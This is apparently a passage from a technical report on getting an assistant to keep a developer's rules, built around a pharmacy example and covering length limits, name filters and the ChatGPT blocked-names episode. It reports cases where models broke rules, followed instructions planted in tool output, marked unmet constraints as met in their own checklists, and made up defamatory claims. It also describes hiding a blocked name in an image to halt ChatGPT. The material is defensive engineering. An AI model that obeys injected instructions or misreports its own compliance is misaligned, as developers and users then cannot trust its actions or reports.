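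A low cap on output tokens is therefore a risky way to keep the pharmacy's replies short. It may cut off the reasoning that helps the model obey the other rules.

Refusals also count as failures. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the possible tasks that they failed, while the Llama models almost never refused. A refusal does not help the customer, but it does not necessarily break any of the pharmacy's rules, so two models with the same score can carry quite different risks.

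Vasileva also included 444 prompts with contradictory rules to see which rule the models would break. When one rule banned the letter "e" and another required a word such as "telephone", the models included the required word 73% of the time and never obeyed the letter ban. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers, the models obeyed the ban 91% of the time. All fifteen models showed the same preferences. If two of a developer's rules can conflict, the model will tend to choose between them according to preferences like these, and it may break the rule the developer cares about.

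### A user who keeps asking for more

Single-prompt tests miss much of what happens in a conversation. A customer may ask for more detail, then for a comparison, then for something more specific, and each request pushes the model toward breaking a rule it obeyed at first.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested this with research planning. Each of 38 briefs described a study for the model to design, with five to eight hard constraints such as a budget or a minimum sample size. Seven models wrote proposals in either one turn or six. In the pressure condition, the user kept asking for improvements, such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component", but never told the model to drop a constraint.

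Forgetting doesn't explain the fall in adherence. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the constraints. Every model could do this correctly in every pressured conversation, once the output cap no longer cut off some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements. Kruthof uses the term "knows-but-violates" for failures in which the model restates the constraints correctly but its final proposal does not fully respect them.

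The measured rate of these failures depends heavily on the judge. Checking most of the constraints required some reading, so Kruthof used two model judges with the same scoring guide.

| Model | Failures according to Claude Opus 4.6 | Failures according to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
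| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

GPT-5.4 did best under both judges, one of which was GPT-5.4 itself. It failed in one conversation out of thirteen under one judge and in two out of five under the other. The model that did worst also differed between the judges.

The two judges agreed much better on the effect of pressure. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average adherence score fell from 3.77 to 3.45 according to Claude Opus 4.6, and from 3.24 to 2.90 according to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was stricter throughout, but both sets of scores fell by about a third of a point. A model judge can thus be good enough to compare two conditions and still give an unreliable failure rate. Conversations in which the user only wrote "Continue." scored about a third of a point higher than the pressured ones, so the requests themselves,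 rather than the number of turns, caused most of the drop.

The high percentages in the table include mild cases, because a proposal counted as a failure if it stretched a single constraint. According to Claude Opus 4.6, the model judge, 91% of the failures went no further than that. Human raters who didn't know which model or condition they were reading found outright violations in 7.7% of the single-turn proposals and 36.6% of the pressured ones. They marked 27 of 486 individual constraints as violated, while the judge marked none of those 27 as violated.

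Such disagreements matter for the part of the personal data rule that needs a judge, but not for the pharmacy's character limit, which code can check.

Most of the decline can happen early in a conversation. Kruthof scored two of the models after every turn. The share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that fell short rose from 42% after the first turn to 79% after the second, then to 87% by the fifth, so a test with one follow-up message would have caught most of its decline. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21%.

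Reminding the models of the brief helped some more than others. When Kruthof had them review it after the second and fourth turns, the failure rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93% to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B. The models' own checks were also unreliable. The prompt asked for a checklist of constraints at the end, and five of the models left 282 constraints unmet, according to the judge. The models listed 229 of these in their checklists, marked 223 as satisfied and flagged a problem with none.

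### A user who asks for what the system prompt forbids

Kruthof's users never contradicted the brief, but a customer of the pharmacy might well do so by asking for a long explanation or the pharmacist's direct line. Developers generally expect the model to follow the system prompt when a user's request conflicts with it, and model makers say it should.

Older models often followed the user's message when it conflicted with the system prompt. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They put one rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, for example at least ten sentences against fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six such conflicts, and tested each conflict again with the two rules swapped.

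When a prompt contained only one of the rules, the models followed it in 74.8% to 90.8% of cases. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system prompt's rule in only 9.6% to 45.8%, depending on the model. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" helped, but the best result was 63.8%, for GPT-4o on the simpler prompts. The models seldom mentioned the conflict.

The models also had biases that had little to do with who gave the instruction. All six produced ordinary lower-case text more often than capitals, and all tended to leave out a keyword when one instruction required it and the other forbade it, which would help a ban on a name. Labelling the rules ("Constraint 1", "Constraint 2") and stating which took priority raised obedience considerably, to over 70% for the larger models. A developer can rarely do this, because it requires knowing the user's conflicting request in advance.

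More recent models do much better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system prompt and user, five times each. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts and in 96.6% of comparison cases without a conflict. GPT-5.4 followed the system prompt in 98.3% of conflicts and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. The two studies used different rules and scoring, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress exactly, but for the best models it is too large to come from those differences alone.

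Several of the conflicts involve rules like the pharmacy's. On average, models obeyed restrictions on topics and on what they may say about brands, including a ban on naming competitors, in 93.8% of cases. They obeyed rules on wording, language and format in 84.5%, and restrictions on disclosing customers' data or the raw output of tools in 82.0%. Strong models differed more on disclosure than their overall scores suggest. Grok 4.20 with reasoning followed the system prompt in 92.7% of all conflicts but in only 68.5% of those about disclosure. An overall score for obedience can therefore hide a weakness in the rule that matters most to a developer.

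An indirect request can also lead a model to break a rule. For a ban on the word "example", the direct request was "Say 'example'", and the indirect one asked for the English meaning of "e.g." and a couple of examples. A customer who innocently asks which pharmacies are open on Sunday is also making an indirect request. Compliance with the rules averaged 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones, but the drop was larger for Grok 4.20 with reasoning, from 96.3% to 86.3%.

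Firmer wording in the system prompt is worth trying. On a set of direct requests, models obeyed a plainly stated rule in 78.3% of cases on average. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, and that closed loopholes such as writing the answer in code, raised this to 93.2%. Qwen 3 235B went from 33.1% to 70.6%, and GPT-5.4 from 98.4% to 100%. The average fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the exact words of a refusal. Replies then had to contain the refusal as well as obey the rule, so the lower score doesn't show that more of them broke the original rule. The added clauses make the prompt longer, so the pharmacy would have to check that the model still obeys its other rules as reliably.

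Conflicting instructions can also reach the model through a tool. In a second set of tests, the user gave an ordinary task, and a tool returned text containing an instruction the user had not given, such as to answer in another language or to close other customers' support tickets. The models ignored such instructions 69.6% of the time on average, ranging from 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B. They followed instructions that changed only the language or format of the answer about half the time. The pharmacy's assistant reads only its own order database, but if that database stores delivery notes typed by customers, a note could also contain an instruction.

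## Length limits: why models miss them and what works

One line of code can check the pharmacy's length rule by counting the characters in the finished message, and it gives the same result every time. Obeying the rule is much harder because the model has to track the count as it writes, estimate how many characters the rest of the answer needs, and finish before passing 300.

The character total is hard to keep track of because the model works with tokens, and it receives each token as its number in the vocabulary. That number doesn't encode the token's length, which is nine characters for " pharmacy" with its leading space and two for " a". The model has to learn these lengths during training, then add up dozens of them while composing the answer.

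### How well models know the length of their own text

In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' estimates of their own output length with the true length. Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, summarised US government reports at target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. The researchers then showed each model its own summaries and asked how many tokens each one contained. For all three models, the average error grew as the summaries got longer, whether length was measured in tokens, words or sentences.

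Llama 3.1 8B estimated words much better than tokens, and it also came closer to word targets, missing them by 33 words on average, compared with 109 tokens for token targets. This doesn't prove that miscounting causes the misses, since estimating the length of a finished text is a different task from keeping count while writing.

Models miscount even very short texts. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, asked 11 models to count the words in English sentences and the characters in Chinese ones. For Chinese, average accuracy fell from 99% with one character to 60% with five and 10% with ten. For English, it was below 20% at ten words. The question was "How many tokens are in the sentence above?", without a definition of "token", so the wording may have caused some of the errors.

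Models also give wrong lengths for text they have just written. In *LIFEBench*, a large test of length instructions, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to end each text with its word count. The models they describe wrote too much and gave too low a count when the limit was short, and wrote too little and gave too high a count when it was long. GLM-4-9B-Chat gave the number in the instruction, regardless of how much it had written. A developer should therefore not rely on a model's statement that its reply fits the limit.

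The network does contain information about length. In *LARFT*, a paper on training models to hit a target length, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple regression to Qwen2.5-7B's internal values at the last token. The regression could estimate the length of the response well from as early as the second layer. They also trained four models only to count the words in texts, which hardly changed how well the models followed length instructions. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, went from 40.9 to 40.7 on a 100-point scale. Better counting is not enough unless the model also learns to use the count when it writes.

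### Upper limits, ranges and exact targets

An upper limit such as "at most 300 characters" allows any shorter text. A range allows any length between a minimum and a maximum, and an exact target allows only one length. Most research on length control uses exact targets, which are the hardest to meet, but the pharmacy needs only an upper limit.

For *LIFEBench*, Zhang and colleagues gave 26 models 360 tasks in English and Chinese. Each task came with exact targets, upper limits and lower limits at ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words, or characters in Chinese. For exact targets, the score depends on *d*, the difference between the actual length and the target as a share of the target:

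score = 100 · e<sup>−2*d*</sup> if the text is too long, and 100 · e<sup>5*d*</sup> if it is too short (*d* is then negative).

A text 10% too long scores 82, and one 10% too short scores 61. Similar formulas apply to upper and lower limits.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to newer models in *Length Value Model*, specifying lengths in tokens (32 to 1,024) instead of words. The table shows results from both versions.

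| Model | Version | Exact target | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Words, 16 to 8,192 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Words, 16 to 8,192 | 55.4 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4o | Words, 16 to 8,192 | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Tokens, 32 to 1,024 | 37.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tokens, 32 to 1,024 | 35.5 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tokens, 32 to 1,024 | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |

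Models scored very well on upper limits in the original test, but many of those limits were thousands of words long, far more than models usually write. With the shorter limits in the token version, the models often wrote too much. The newer models' lower scores don't show that they have become worse, because the lengths differ and a limit in tokens is harder to judge than one in words. But the scores do show that a high average for "at most" limits is weak evidence that a model will keep to one as short as the pharmacy's.

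These scores also don't measure how often models exceed the limit, since a reply one word over loses almost nothing. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) measured violations directly in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. They took 802 general requests and capped each answer at the length of the shortest one that three strong models had written without a limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in 49.3% of answers, Claude 3 Opus in 37.0% and the much smaller Llama 3 8B in 7.0%. These models are now old, but their ranking suggests that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at staying within a limit.

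Ranges fall between the other two kinds in difficulty. Some results for "exact" targets are results for ranges, because the researchers accept a small error. Xiao and colleagues count a word target as met if the text is within 10 words of it. With a plain instruction, Qwen3-8B met the target in only 6% of its summaries.

### Making the model count in writing

A model can keep a more reliable count if it writes the count down. In Xie and Lee's method, the prompt tells the model to put a number before every word, starting at the target and going down by one each time. A three-word reply would look like this:

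`<3>Your <2>order <1>arrived. <0>`

The model no longer has to remember a total, because the previous number is always in the text. Software deletes the numbers afterwards.

On free text, where the task was to write a passage of exactly *N* words, with *N* between 1 and 1,000, GPT-4.1 hit the target in 1.9% of cases with a plain instruction and 94.2% with the countdown. The countdown worked less well when the model also had to answer a question well. GPT-4.1's results on 175 such tasks were as follows, with a model judge scoring answer quality.

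| Method | Exactly on target | Quality | Extra calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 9.7% | 4.84 | 0 |
| Countdown | 74.9% | 4.06 | 0 |
| Free draft, then countdown, in one response | 66.9% | 5.33 | 0 |
| Repeated revision with earlier attempts in view | 67.4% | 5.78 | About 8 |

The paper's abstract reports above 95% on this test, but the detailed results show 74.9%. The quality scores suggest that numbering each word interferes with writing, and that drafting first avoids much of the damage.

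The countdown can also produce large misses. On the same tasks, it raised Qwen3-8B's share of exact hits from 2.3% to 40.6%, but the average error rose from 23 words to 464. A few very long outputs can cause such a rise, and they matter more than the extra exact hits when the limit is a maximum. The method also works poorly for counting characters, because a 300-character English reply would need 300 numbers.

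In *Plan-and-Write*, a method from Amazon's cloud division, the model counts upwards instead. Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) told it to number each word of a draft and then rewrite the same words as a paragraph. They tested six models on summaries of one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders, with exact targets from 20 to 5,000 words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average deviation from the target fell from 14.1% to 8.8%. One of the method's two versions helped four of the six models, but for stories the plain instruction worked better for five of the six.

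The second step is a weak point, because any change the model makes while rewriting can alter the count. The numbering also made Qwen 2.5 7B take 1.57 times as long to respond, with no real gain in accuracy. A deviation of 8.8% would still be too large for a hard limit without a margin.

### Letting software count while the model writes

Software can do the counting instead, so the model only has to plan. Xiao and colleagues pause the model at the end of each sentence, count what it has written so far, and add a short note with the total to its input before it continues. The prompt explains what the notes mean, and the method needs no training.

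When Qwen3-8B wrote summaries with targets of 100 to 400 words, the share within 10 words of the target rose from 6.1% to 47.5%. The average error fell from 61 words to 21, and quality scores barely changed. When the target was a number of sentences, the share of exact hits rose from 35.6% to 79.5%.

On general questions, the notes sometimes led the model to reach the target but give a worse answer. Qwen3-8B's quality score fell from 8.06 to 7.50 with word targets. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers, with the notes inserted, brought quality back to 8.07 and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Interrupting generation to insert the notes can slow down a system that serves many users at once, and the developer needs control over the generation process.

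The Length Value Model, or LenVM, steers every token. It is a second model that estimates how much text is still to come. If *r* tokens remain, its training target is

*V* = −(1 − *γ*<sup>*r*</sup>),

where *γ* is a fixed number slightly below 1. With *γ* = 0.99, for example, *V* is about −0.63 when 100 tokens remain and −0.10 when 10 remain. This keeps all values between −1 and 0, however long the text is. At each step, the software takes the main model's likeliest next tokens and asks LenVM for the value that would follow each one. For an exact target, it picks the token whose value best matches the number of tokens left. For an upper limit, it picks the one that points to the earliest ending.

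Zhang and colleagues compared this method with several others on exact token targets, using Qwen2.5-7B as the main model.

| Method | Calls | Average deviation | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Countdown | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Best of eight answers | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| LenVM | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Feedback between segments | 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
| Repeated revision | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
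| Repeated revision with LenVM | 8 | 6% | 83.6 |

The countdown made the results worse here, perhaps because the model is small and has to count in tokens. Asking for eight answers and keeping the one closest to the requested length nearly doubled the score, and any developer can do this with any model. LenVM requires access to the token probabilities and takes 1.9 times as long as normal generation, even with a shortcut that skips most steps.

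For upper limits, LenVM's effect depended on the main model. It raised Qwen3-30B's score from 87.0 to 99.4 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 98.5 to 96.1.

### Training a model to hit a length

Yuan and colleagues trained models to respect upper limits by modifying ordinary preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They added a word limit to each request. If the better answer exceeded the limit and the worse one did not, they swapped the labels, so the model learned to prefer the answer within the limit. Llama 2 70B exceeded the limit 65.8% of the time after training on the original pairs alone, and 7.1% after training on both the original and modified pairs. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, the model trained only on the original pairs exceeded almost all of them, while the model trained on both sets exceeded fewer than 10%.

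LARFT, from March 2026, trains for exact word targets by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the target is *c* words and the answer has *L*, the reward is

*R* = max(0, 1 − |*L* − *c*| / *c*).

A 90-word answer scores 0.9 when the target is 100 words. The model is also given its own answers again and learns to state how many words they contain. The weight of this counting task is highest at the start of training and falls to zero by the end.

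Zhang and colleagues trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 8,732 examples. This improved results on three tests of length control by an average of 20.92 points. Qwen2.5-7B's average deviation on *LIFEBench* fell from 31.0% to 10.8%. Combining the counting task with the length reward gave better results on most measures than the length reward alone, so counting practice helps when the model is also learning to control length.

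General ability fell only slightly on average, by 1.45 points over four tests, but the effect was uneven. The paper's text gives 2.02 points as the largest drop on tests of knowledge, mathematics and science, yet its detailed results show Llama 3.1 8B falling from 82.49 to 74.52 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training with the length reward alone caused about the same loss, so the counting task is probably not the cause. Anyone who trains a model for length should therefore test it afterwards on the tasks it will be used for.

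The reward would also need to change for the pharmacy. With a target of 300, a reply of 301 would get 0.997, even though it breaks the rule just as a reply of 400 does.

### What a token cap guarantees

Model interfaces usually let the developer set a maximum number of output tokens, and the software stops the model when it reaches that number. The cap doesn't make the model plan a shorter answer, so the text may end mid-sentence.

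Zhang and colleagues measured how a token cap hurts accuracy on GSM8K, counting truncated solutions as wrong. With a cap that held the average output to about 200 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 6% of the problems. The same model solved about 63% when LenVM steered it towards shorter solutions, which also averaged about 200 tokens. The model could often solve a problem in fewer tokens, but the cap alone didn't make it write shorter solutions.

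A token cap does not enforce a character limit either, because the number of characters per token varies. A cap low enough to keep every reply within 300 characters would also cut off many replies that would have fit.

Developers can detect a truncated response by checking its `stop_reason` field, which Anthropic's API includes in every successful response. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, `end_turn` means the model finished naturally, and `max_tokens` means it reached the cap. `model_context_window_exceeded` also indicates truncation. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* advises developers to check the field every time, and its sample code sends truncated responses to a separate function before anything uses the text.

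When a reply is cut off, Anthropic advises raising the cap or letting the model continue. For the pharmacy, continuing would only make a long reply longer. Its developer sets the cap far above the length of a normal reply, with room for any reasoning, and uses it only to stop runaway output. A reply with the stop reason `max_tokens` counts as a failure even if its visible part has fewer than 300 characters, because it may lack its ending. The stop reason `end_turn` shows only that the reply is complete, so the software still has to count the characters.

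### Keeping the pharmacy's reply under 300 characters

The pharmacy combines a lower limit in the prompt with a count in code, a second call to shorten long replies, and a fixed text for the rest. Suppose a customer asks when to collect an order, and the model drafts this reply:

> Thanks for your message! Order PH-204913 is ready to collect from our branch at 2 Marlow Road. We are open 9am to 6pm Monday to Friday and 9am to 1pm on Saturday. Please bring proof of identity. If somebody else is collecting the order, they will need to bring a note signed by you.

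The draft has 332 characters. Cutting it at 300 would end the message with "they will nee". Dropping the last sentence would leave a tidy message of 236 characters, but a relative might then turn up without the signed note. The software instead sends the draft back to the model with its measured length and asks for a shorter version that keeps every fact:

> Order PH-204913 is ready at our branch, 2 Marlow Road. We are open 9am to 6pm Monday to Friday and 9am to 1pm on Saturday. Please bring proof of identity. Anyone collecting for you needs a note signed by you.

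This version has 208 characters. The software recounts them and repeats the checks for personal data and the rival's name, because a rewrite can introduce new violations.

Amazon's advertising system uses a similar second step. Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, needed headlines of under 30 characters, often for search terms that took up more than half the limit. Whatever prompt they tried, most headlines were too long, so they had the model write twice as many as they needed and used a second call to shorten them. This met the limit in two calls, whereas the earlier method could take up to ten attempts.

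The developer can reduce the number of second calls by asking for less than the real limit. The difference between the two is a safety margin. As an invented example, suppose that ordinary replies average 92% of the length the prompt allows, with a standard deviation of 10% of that length, and that the lengths follow a bell curve. If the prompt asks for at most *N* characters, the chance that an ordinary reply exceeds 300 is

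1 − Φ((300 − 0.92*N*) / (0.10*N*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations above the average. Suppose also that in 50 of every 10,000 conversations the customer insists on a full explanation, and the model goes over 300 whatever the prompt says. The table gives approximate numbers for 10,000 replies.

| Limit in the prompt | Average length of ordinary replies | Ordinary replies over 300 | All replies over 300 |
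|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 276 | 2,110 | 2,160 |
| 280 | 258 | 650 | 700 |
| 260 | 239 | 100 | 150 |
| 240 | 221 | 5 | 55 |

Lowering the limit from 300 to 260 cuts the violation rate from about 22% to 1.5%. Lowering it to 240 prevents most of the remaining violations in ordinary conversations, but it makes every reply shorter and can't help with the 50 difficult conversations, so 260 is a sensible choice in this example. Developers of real systems should measure the lengths of actual drafts, because a few very long replies can matter more than the average.

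A prompt can state a length limit in a different unit from the one the check uses. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), which lists prompt changes that work or fail for particular models, describes limits in characters or sentences as unreliable for GPT-5 and recommends limits in words. The pharmacy could compare "at most 40 words" with "at most 260 characters" in the prompt, and count the characters in the output in both cases.

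If the second call succeeds nine times in ten, 15 of the 150 long replies are still too long. For those, the software sends the 60-character fixed text from the specification. For common questions, the developer can write more useful templates, such as one with the order number, the branch and its opening hours. The software must also count the characters in each completed template, because a long branch address could push the message over the limit.

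The final count stops any message over 300 characters from reaching a customer, whatever limit the prompt gives. The safety margin only affects how often the pharmacy pays for a second call and how often a customer gets a template instead of an answer. If the prompt gave a limit of 300 and the success rate stayed the same, the pharmacy would make 2,160 second calls and send 216 templates.

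## Forbidden names and words: matching them and blocking them

Code can also check the ban on naming Marlow Health by searching every outgoing message for the name. The search takes more care than a character count because the model can write the name in many ways and harmless names can contain the same words.

### From a plain search to a better matcher

The simplest matcher checks at each position in the message whether the next 13 characters are exactly "Marlow Health". It misses "MARLOW HEALTH" because computers store upper-case and lower-case letters as different numbers. The usual fix is to convert both the message and the name to lower case before comparing them. Case folding is a more thorough conversion that also turns the German "ß" into "ss", so "Strauß" matches "STRAUSS".

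Two texts can look identical but consist of different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, can represent the "é" in "José" as one character or as a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. Unicode normalisation converts both to the same form. One version, NFKC, also replaces non-breaking spaces and the extra-wide letters used in East Asian typesetting with ordinary ones. It leaves some invisible characters in place, such as the zero-width space, so the matcher has to delete those separately. The matcher makes all these changes to a copy of the message.

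A matcher also has to detect where words begin and end, since a plain search for "Ann" finds it in "planned". The pharmacy has the same problem if a local walking group is called Marlow Healthy Hearts. A clinic next to one of its branches might also be called Marlow Health Centre, though it is unconnected with the rival. Both names break the rule as written, although the developer never meant to ban them. The developer therefore amends the rule to match the rival's name only as whole words and to allow the clinic's full name.

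After folding and normalising the text, the better matcher looks for this pattern:

`\bmarlow[ -]*health\b`

The `\b` at each end matches the edge of a word, and `[ -]*` matches any number of spaces or hyphens, including none. The matcher ignores any match within a name on its exception list, which so far contains only the clinic's name.

The next table compares this matcher with two cruder ones on ten invented messages. The first six break the amended rule and the last four comply.

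| Message | Exact search for "Marlow Health" | Search for "marlow" in any case | Better matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You asked whether Marlow Health is cheaper." | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| "MARLOW HEALTH opens on Sundays." | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "Marlow-Health may have it in stock." | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "Prices are on marlowhealth.example." | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| "Marlow Health delivers too." (non-breaking space in the name) | Missed | Caught | Caught |
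| "Marlow Health has it." (Cyrillic "а" in "Marlow") | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| "Our branch is at 2 Marlow Road." | Passed | False alarm | Passed |
| "The car park in Marlow Road is closed." | Passed | False alarm | Passed |
| "We are next to Marlow Health Centre." | False alarm | False alarm | Passed |
| "Marlow Healthy Hearts meets on Monday." | False alarm | False alarm | Passed |
| **Errors** | **7** | **5** | **1** |

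These messages are deliberately awkward, so the totals don't show how often each matcher would fail on ordinary replies. The search for "marlow" could do much worse on those. If 1,000 of 10,000 replies gave the address of the Marlow Road branch and 20 others named the rival, the search would raise 1,000 false alarms to catch 20 violations, a precision of about 2%.

The message that all three matchers missed contains a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a" but has a different Unicode number. Normalisation doesn't merge the two because they are different letters. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of look-alike characters that matchers can use to convert such letters. The pharmacy has a simpler option because its replies should fit the GSM-7 character set, which has no Cyrillic letters. Its software can block any reply that contains a letter outside that set. With this check added,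 the software makes no errors on the ten messages.

The amended rule still forbids one harmless phrase. The rule ignores capitals, so the matcher flags "Marlow health checks start on Monday" even when the model means checks at the Marlow Road branch. The developer accepts this because the model can easily reword the sentence, and a case-sensitive rule would let "marlow health" through.

### Other forms of a name

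In some languages, the ending of a name changes with its role in the sentence. In Polish, Anna Nowak becomes "Anny Nowak" in a phrase meaning "Anna Nowak's order", and a search for "Anna Nowak" misses it. The developer can list every form of the name, or the program can reduce each word to a base form before comparing. A stemmer cuts off endings by rule, and a lemmatiser finds the dictionary form. Stemmers sometimes merge unrelated words. For example, a widely used English stemmer reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers".

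Nicknames need a list because no spelling rule connects "Bob" with "Robert". The list also needs initials and changes of order, such as "R. Smith" and "Smith, Robert". Each short form causes more false alarms, because "R. Smith" could also be Rachel Smith. The pharmacy's developer adds "Marlow Healthcare" to the list because customers would take it for the rival, but leaves out "MH" because it is also a common abbreviation of "mental health".

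A matcher can tolerate misspellings by allowing a small edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes that separate two strings. "Marlow Helth" is one change away from the forbidden name "Marlow Health", but so is "Harlow Health", which could be a real clinic in the town of Harlow. Tolerating misspellings makes more sense for names that people type than for names that a model writes, because a model seldom misspells a name it has learned unless somebody asks it to.

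Names in other scripts are harder still to match. If a customer writes in Russian, the model may answer with "Марлоу Хелс", which spells the English sounds in Cyrillic. Converting this back letter by letter gives something like "Marlou Khels", which doesn't match either. The filter for an assistant that replies in several languages needs the name's usual spelling in each.

No matcher of this kind catches a description that replaces the name. "The big chain across the road from our branch" may tell a customer which company the assistant means, but it doesn't break the pharmacy's rule as written, so the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable. The gap can be more serious with people. "The Australian mayor who exposed bribery at a banknote printer" identifies Brian Hood as surely as his name does, and his was one of the names that OpenAI's ChatGPT could not write.

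### The names that ChatGPT could not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed to answer a question about David Mayer. It began an answer, then the text disappeared and the error message "I'm unable to produce a response" replaced it, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the chat then ended, and that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a prompt. Users found three more such names: Brian Hood, the television presenter David Faber and the Italian lawyer Guido Scorza.

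The behaviour suggests a simple text search outside the model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that the names caused no problem through OpenAI's API, the interface developers use to reach its models. The search must also have covered the output. In an article quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2024), Zittrain described getting the error from questions whose answer was his name. 404 Media found that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also triggered it. But ChatGPT did answer questions about "David de Rothschild", whose full name is David Mayer de Rothschild.

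The reasons for the individual blocks are much less certain.

| Name | What is documented | What is guesswork |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, Australian mayor | ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty of bribery. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. | The name block was OpenAI's way of doing so. |
| Jonathan Turley, US law professor | ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him. He wrote about it but did not sue. | His public complaint led to the block. |
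| Guido Scorza, Italian data protection lawyer | In 2023 he explained online how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data. | His own request led to the block. |
| Jonathan Zittrain, US law professor | He had not asked for a block and did not know the reason for it. | It had to do with his writing on AI. |
| David Faber, US television presenter | No dispute with OpenAI was publicly known. | He had made a privacy request. |
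| David Mayer | OpenAI called the block a mistake. | It was meant for one particular David Mayer. |

Hood's case is the best documented. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case at Note Printing Australia, although his lawyers said he was the employee who had reported the bribes. Ars Technica first encountered the block on his name in mid-2023, a few months after OpenAI's agreement with him. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that the chatbot placed his supposed harassment on a trip to Alaska that never happened and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article.

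Journalists disagreed about how much they knew. Ars Technica concluded that OpenAI had probably blocked the other names after complaints about invented facts. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* called this the same speculation everyone else had offered. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, answered in the comments that OpenAI knew of the reporting and had not disputed it. OpenAI's silence is weak evidence, because the company may have had other reasons for it. One counterexample is the radio host Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation but whose name ChatGPT still wrote.

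An OpenAI spokesman first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. The company later told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", meaning David Mayer, and that it was working on a fix. By 3 December 2024, ChatGPT could write the name again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still produced the error.

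OpenAI never said which David Mayer, if any, the tool was meant to protect. One popular theory named David Mayer de Rothschild, who told The Guardian that he hadn't requested it. Another named a theatre historian in Manchester who had died in 2023. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024) reports that a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had used the historian's name as an alias. Mayer's family said that this had disrupted his travel, payments and academic correspondence for years. OpenAI wouldn't say whether the block had anything to do with him. If this theory is right, the watch list and OpenAI's block both affected people who merely shared a name with the person each was meant for.

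A matcher recognises a string of letters but cannot determine which person it refers to. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil was named David Mayer. Every harmless mention of another David Mayer triggers a false alarm, and for a common name false alarms may far outnumber mentions of the person the block is for. A context check can reduce false alarms, for instance by blocking "Brian Hood" only near words such as "mayor" or "bribery", but it then misses a false accusation that uses different words.

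An attacker can also use a blocked name to stop the chatbot. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely visible letters into an image of a mathematics problem, and ChatGPT broke off for no reason a user could see. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could include a blocked name to keep ChatGPT from processing its pages. Both tricks were possible because the filter stopped the conversation. A filter that replaced the name and let the conversation continue would have given an attacker much less.

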